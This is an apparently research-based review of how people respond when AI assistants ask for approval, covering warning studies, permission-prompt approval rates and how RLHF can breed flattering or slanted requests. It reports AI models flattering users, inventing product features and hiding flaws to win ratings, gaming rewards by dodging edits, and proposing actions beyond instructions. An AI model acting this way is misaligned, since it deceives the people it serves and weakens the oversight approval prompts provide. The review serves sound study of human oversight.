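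Telling people who the AI is biased against doesn't reliably make a warning more effective. It helped in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, but revealing the AI's side had no detectable added effect in Orchinik and Rand's. The general warnings used in the two experiments may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison described a flaw that AI companies try to correct, whereas Orchinik and Rand mentioned manipulation. People may become more resistant when they suspect a motive, even if they don't know which way the AI will push. The results on disclosing a chatbot's goal and instructions fit this explanation.

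The timing of the warnings explains less about why some worked and others didn't. All the successful warnings came before the conversation, but so did one that failed to protect users of a slanted writing assistant. The warning about flattery stayed on the screen throughout and also failed, so seeing a warning alongside the biased text isn't enough.

Warnings may work better in conversation, where people can object, than in essay writing, where someone accepting suggested phrases has nobody to argue with. DiGiuseppe and Robison found signs that people argued back more after an effective warning, as did Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. But conversation doesn't guarantee that a warning will work, since "Sponsored" labels had no reliable effect on book buyers in the chatbot experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

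Knowing about the influence may also protect people only when they have a view of their own to defend. The book buyers probably had weak preferences, and people talking to a flattering chatbot would have had to argue against themselves. This might explain why telling investors about a bank's interest in their choice of fund didn't help, since many seemed to understand the funds poorly. In the political experiments, by contrast, most people had an opinion, and the chatbot argued against it.

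One result counts against this explanation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that disclosing the chatbot's goal had a different effect on people who initially opposed the policy. A clearer test would give the same warning to people having a conversation and people writing an essay, with both groups covering topics they already had views about and topics that were new to them.

Chance may also explain some of the disagreement between studies. The experiment on warnings about writing assistants could easily have failed to detect a reduction in influence of a quarter, which is about what DiGiuseppe and Robison found with nearly twice as many participants.

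The bakery owner already knows that an AI wrote the approval request, so a label saying so would probably be useless. A notice that the packaging supplier pays the assistant's maker a commission might help more, especially if the owner can reply with a question instead of only tapping a button. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that disclosures may lose their effect as people get used to them, and the owner could see the same notice hundreds of times a year. Disclosures also work only if the company is honest about its aims and knows of any bias in its model.

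## What people do when an AI asks for approval, and what carries over

People approve most of what an AI assistant asks to do, including many actions that are dangerous or go beyond their instructions. When a request includes more of the relevant facts, they reject more of the bad actions and slightly more of the good ones. Nobody deliberately slanted the requests in these studies, so the results show how readily people approve plain requests. Estimating how much a slant would increase approval requires comparing approval requests, feature by feature, with the essays, summaries and recommendations in other experiments.

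### Commands and plans

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI, and four relied at least partly on frequent requests for permission. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode requested approval for every action its permission settings covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any of these actions in advance.

The largest set of figures on how people respond when an AI asks for approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs commands on a developer's computer. Users approve 97% of its requests to take a single step, such as running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for a piece of work.

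The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully people read each request, because most commands are probably routine and a careful developer would approve nearly all of them. The rate also excludes commands that users have allowed to run without asking. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written a rule that allows certain commands to do so, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The rate therefore includes few answers from the most permissive users.

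Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to see whether people catch a dangerous request. The testers worked in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

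Developers working on their own projects might refuse dangerous commands more often, since the testers had no files to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most permission prompts in Claude Code. Still, the refusal rate would have to be nearly four times as high for half of the testers to have refused.

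The 39% for plans suggests that people push back when a request gives them something to disagree with. But a plan covers a whole approach to a job, usually in ordinary language, while a single command is usually one small step in work the user has already asked for. Rejecting a plan may only mean "change the third step", and users might reject plans more often simply because more of them need changing.

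People can also reject many plans without rejecting the right ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied people supervising AI agents on everyday tasks and found that the agents' plans could be "convincingly wrong". Involving people in the planning didn't make their trust match the plans' quality. People improved the results when they repaired a flawed plan, but they sometimes spoiled a good one. A preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), suggests that letting a model refine its plan may increase people's trust without making them better at judging the plan.

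The bakery assistant's message is like a command prompt in that it asks about one action and the owner can answer with one tap. But its content is closer to a plan, because it commits the business for a year and the owner can understand every word. So neither the 3% nor the 39% is a good forecast of how often an owner would refuse.

### What the approver sees

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed actions that an assistant proposed in email, shared documents and purchasing. Each made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half of the proposed actions were legitimate, and half broke the user's instructions. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw the requests in a different format.

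| What the approver saw | Safe actions approved | Unsafe actions approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 90.0% | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

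Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points from the plainest format to the fullest, while safe approvals fell by only six. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The two fullest formats contain the same facts but arrange them differently. After statistical adjustment, the last format reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points more than the one before it, but plausible values range from a reduction of almost 20 points to an increase of about four, so the study can't show that the arrangement helped.

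Even with the fullest format, people approved about a quarter of the actions that broke an instruction shown on the same screen. At the speeds people reviewed requests, someone who answers 50 a day would spend about 28 minutes on the fullest format, compared with about 14 minutes on short descriptions.

The volunteers had nothing at stake, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers also had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose assistant rarely makes a mistake.

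### How much a yes tells you

An approval is evidence that an action is safe only if people approve safe actions more often than unsafe ones, and the evidence is stronger when the ratio between the two approval rates is higher. With the short description, people approved 91.7% of safe actions and 55.0% of unsafe ones, so they were 1.67 times as likely to approve a safe action as an unsafe one. With the fullest format, the rates were 85.8% and 24.2%, a ratio of 3.55.

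To turn this into a probability, we also need to know how often the assistant asks to do something safe in the first place. Suppose 90% of its requests are safe, which means odds of 9 to 1. Then

odds that an approved action is safe = odds before the answer × ratio.

The odds become 9 × 1.67 = 15 to 1, or 94%, with the short description and 9 × 3.55 = 32 to 1, or 97%, with the fullest format.

The same result can be expressed per 1,000 requests, of which 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. With short descriptions, people approve about 825 of the safe requests and 55 of the unsafe ones. With the fullest format, they approve about 772 and 24. The fullest format therefore stops about 31 more unsafe actions, but also about 53 more safe ones.

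Most of the 94% is due to the assistant rather than the person, because approving everything without reading would already give 90%. A refusal is stronger evidence than an approval. People who saw the short description refused 45.0% of unsafe actions and 8.3% of safe ones, a ratio of 5.4. The additional facts in the fullest format made approvals more informative but hardly changed the ratio for refusals (75.8 / 14.2 = 5.3). Because most requests in this example are safe, more than 60% of the refused actions would still have been safe.

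In real use, a yes may be weaker evidence than either format suggests. If Anthropic's testers approved ordinary commands as often as Claude Code's users do, the ratio was 97 / 86.4 = 1.12, and a yes would raise a 90% probability only to 91%. This estimate is rough because it combines two groups of people, but it fits the idea that people look less hard for bad requests when they are rare.

An assistant that argues for whatever it proposes can lower the ratio further. In the two-fund experiment, the equivalent ratio was 1.8 (64 / 36) for people without advice and 1.3 (87 / 66) when a chatbot promoted the fund.

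### When people write the rules themselves

Users can also control an assistant by deciding in advance what it may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

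In one group, the assistant asked users to approve every action. They approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the extra ones, a ratio of 2.3. If 90% of requests were for required actions, an approval would raise the probability that an action was required to about 95%. However, users may still welcome an extra action. 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

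Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant made its request. At that point they were more permissive than the people without rules, approving 133 of the 199 extra actions they were asked about (67%). In total, 148 extra actions went ahead in this group, including the 133 that users explicitly approved.

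People who had chosen "never" received no requests of that kind, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain the whole difference. The group faced 245 extra actions, and even if we count every one that didn't produce a request as a refusal, the approval rate is 54%, well above 40%. Yan assigned later recruits only to the rule-writing group, but the difference was similar among earlier recruits, who were assigned at random.

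The study can't show why writing rules made people more permissive. They may have felt that choosing "ask" was precaution enough, or assumed that a request their rules hadn't blocked was probably acceptable. People reported a strong sense of control under every arrangement, so a principal's sense of control is poor evidence that the assistant is staying within its instructions.

### The experiment that is missing

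None of these studies varied how favourably the assistant described an action. Hossain and colleagues varied which facts people saw and how the screen arranged them. Yan kept the wording neutral and identical for everyone, and lists varying it as future work. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to receive either a slanted or a neutral approval request from their own assistant.

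In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands and slipped in things they hadn't requested. People who had no help in spotting these tactics went along with 71.7% of the slanted recommendations. Across the whole study, 80% of participants never flagged any. But every participant received slanted recommendations, so the experiment can't show how many of these choices people would have made anyway.

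*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant's own questions in a randomized experiment, although the questions were neutral. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as which earbuds to buy or which flat to rent, using a written brief that listed requirements the assistant's recommendation had to meet. Each person received three recommendations, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and each possible answer came with an advantage and a drawback.

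People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations without changes, compared with 46% in the other group. They accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% vs. 61%) but also more of the faulty ones (52% vs. 39%). Their approval was therefore a slightly weaker sign that a recommendation was correct, since they were about 1.5 times as likely to accept a correct recommendation as a faulty one, compared with about 1.6 times in the other group. They also spent less time on each recommendation (55 seconds vs. 81).

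The people who were asked questions had some reason to accept more recommendations, because theirs took account of their answers, while software chose the other group's preferences at random. But the questions also seem to have distracted people from mistakes. They accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the plan that a question had dealt with, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They also pointed out the mistake less often in the first case (23% against 37%). An example of the first case is someone who wanted to fit a smart lock without help and got a lock suited to that, but with a two-week delivery time when the brief required installation within a week.

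The bakery's assistant could produce this effect without any slant. It might ask whether the owner prefers a fixed price or the freedom to switch. If the owner chose a fixed price, a proposal to renew for twelve months on those terms would seem to settle the matter, and the owner might not think to ask about late deliveries.

### Who writes the words, and who can check them

The assistant usually writes the description, the options and the question that an approver sees, so a slant can enter in more places than it can in a writing suggestion. Letting approvers correct the text might not help much, because people rarely edited AI drafts of their own opinions.

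The findings on choices carry over to approvals better than the findings on attitudes, because approvers write nothing and writing may be part of what changes attitudes. The people who picked a sponsored book or the worse fund hadn't written an essay in its favour, so their situation was closer to that of someone who taps "renew".

Being able to check a request helps only if people check it. Zheng and colleagues displayed the requirements beside each recommendation, so participants could find every mistake by comparing the two. Participants still accepted many faulty recommendations and opened the supporting sources for fewer than half of the recommendations they saw. Investors in the two-fund experiment could see both funds' fees, and most of them took the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it.

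The bakery owner would have to work harder than any of these participants, because the delivery records are in another file. The study by Hossain and colleagues suggests that including such facts in the request would help considerably. Slant from vague or flattering wording should therefore carry over strongly to short requests and less to requests that include the facts.

A slant that comes from omitting alternatives should carry over to both, because even a full record of the renewal can still leave out the rival.

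### Repetition

Most participants in the influence experiments used a slanted model only once. Someone whose approval an AI assistant needs may answer its requests thousands of times, which could make them either better at judging the requests or less attentive to them.

Whether people stop relying on an AI's unhelpful suggestions seems to depend on whether they learn how their decisions turned out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly received hints from an AI. When people received feedback, their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful ones barely changed (32% to 28%). Without feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints showed no clear decline.

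An approver often gets no feedback on what a slanted request conceals. If boxes arrive late, the bakery owner finds out and may read the next "They have been reliable" with more suspicion. But the owner never finds out that a rival would have charged 6% less. With repeated requests, people should therefore learn to discount false or exaggerated claims, but omissions can keep influencing them indefinitely.

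Even where feedback exists, people may be too busy to use it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study with 18 interviews and 115 survey responses, software practitioners said they adjusted their scrutiny to how much they trusted the assistant, how important the task was and how much time they had. An assistant with a good record would get less scrutiny on all its requests, including the few where its interests differ from the user's. This is a reason to expect a familiar assistant to influence people more than an unfamiliar chatbot would in a single session.

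### Stakes

Sceptics expect people to take more care when a mistake would have real consequences for them, and the same practitioners report doing so. They were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but drew firmer boundaries around sensitive data, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Participants in Yan's study made similar distinctions even though nothing real was at stake. Only about a third of those who answered every request approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, far fewer than approved the phone call.

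However, people can respond only to the stakes they notice. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 people in the United States which personal data an imaginary assistant could share for various tasks. Participants withheld their social security number in about 46% of cases, even where the task needed it. But about 89% of decisions about the name of an online workspace, which sounds harmless, allowed sharing that the task didn't require. Participants' caution depended partly on how sensitive the data seemed, not just on whether the assistant needed it.

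High stakes should therefore weaken a slant's influence when an action looks serious, but they offer little protection when an expensive action looks routine. An assistant's wording can affect how the action looks. "Shall I renew for twelve months?" sounds routine, but "Shall I commit £10,000 to a supplier without asking anyone else for a price?" could describe the same contract and would probably make the owner stop and think.

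We can't tell from the approval studies how much real stakes matter, because participants didn't risk their own money or files. Anthropic's 97% figure comes from people doing real work, but nobody knows how many of those requests they should have refused.

### A goal set beforehand

People who wrote about social media with a slanted assistant had no particular aim except to finish an essay. A principal often has a particular aim and can compare a request with it. The experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that this helps. Participants first chose which data they thought each task needed, then answered the assistant's requests, some of which included data the task didn't need. They refused to share the unneeded data 62.5% of the time when they had already judged it unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they had wrongly thought it necessary.

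Part of this difference may arise because some data are obviously irrelevant, and so are easy both to rule out beforehand and to refuse later. Still, in more than a third of cases, people agreed to share data they had themselves judged unnecessary, even though every question carried a warning that the assistant might ask for too much.

How specific the goal is probably matters too. In Yan's experiment, a rule to "ask" expressed caution but set no standard for the answer, and people still approved most of the extra actions they were asked about. Suppose the bakery owner had instead told the assistant, "Renew only if nobody offers the same boxes for at least 5% less." The rival's offer would then be relevant, and leaving it out would break an instruction. Without such a goal, the omission is just a choice about what to include in a short message.

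The findings on influence should apply least when the person asked for approval has already set a specific condition and the request shows whether the action meets it, and most when the assistant raises something the person hasn't thought about. A condition set in advance may protect the person less if the assistant also helped set the goal, since a model's early description of a problem can affect which solutions people look for.

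### Assistants that learn from approval

The bakery's assistant has no instruction to favour renewal, but its training could lead it to do so. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers have people compare a model's answers, build a scoring program that predicts which answers people prefer, and adjust the model to produce answers with higher scores. If people prefer answers that please them to answers that serve their interests, the model learns to give pleasing answers.

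*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the well-known example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering after an update in April 2025. When a user claimed to feel like a god and a prophet, it praised the user instead of questioning the claim.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this kind of training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In their account, training makes each answer more common in proportion to e^(β × score), where β measures how strongly the developer trains for high scores. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. In computational tests, the researchers found that agreeing answers often scored higher, and that this changed the models' behaviour in every set-up they tried.

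Their work concerns false beliefs and not approval requests, but the same formula applies to any feature of a text that affects its score. Suppose the score of a request is simply the share of owners who approve it. In the invented bakery experiment, that was 66% for the slanted message and 52% for the neutral one. If an assistant can write either version, then

odds of a slanted message after training = odds before × e^(β × (0.66 − 0.52)).

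If the assistant initially writes the slanted version 20% of the time, the odds of a slanted message are 0.25. With β = 10 they rise to about 1, so half of its messages are slanted. With β = 20 they rise to about 4, or 80% of messages. This process can't increase the share of slanted messages if the assistant never writes any. But if it writes them occasionally and they win slightly more approvals, the share can rise without anyone intending it.

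Training on approval can also improve an assistant's proposals, since better actions could win more approvals. Which effect is stronger depends on what approvers can see when they answer. Better proposals score higher if approvers can recognise bad ones, but otherwise a reassuring description may score as well as a good proposal and be easier to produce.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, demonstrated the harmful effect with simulated customers. They trained small language models to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger model played the shoppers and rated the advice. The researchers also scored each shopper's actual outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

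When shoppers gave their ratings immediately after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but worsened their actual results. Eventually the average result fell below zero, so on average shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. The models had learned to exaggerate or invent good features and hide bad ones. In one case, a model told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, when neither did.

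The shop resembles the bakery in the ways that matter here, because in both the assistant can see records that the person can't easily see, and the reward comes before the consequences. But the models were small and the shoppers weren't people, so the experiment shows only that this kind of training can produce a slant, not that it has done so in the assistants people use.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, provides evidence from a real product. The company Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, by turning users' responses into rewards, and can release an updated version every five hours. At one point, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

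So training on users' reactions can change when an assistant asks questions, for reasons unrelated to what the user needs. In this case the assistant asked too often, and Jackson and colleagues don't report any change in how favourably it described its proposals. A change in wording might be harder to notice than a fall in editing, which shows up in a simple count, because a rise in approvals would look like an improvement.

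Waiting for the outcome before rating an assistant removes part of the problem. When Liang and colleagues let the simulated shoppers see what they had bought before giving a rating, training improved the shoppers' real results as well as their satisfaction. Satisfaction and real results matched most closely when the shoppers had complete rather than limited information about the outcome. A bakery owner who rates the renewal after three months of deliveries has only limited information. Late boxes would lower the rating, but the rival's lower price would affect it only if someone showed that price to the owner.
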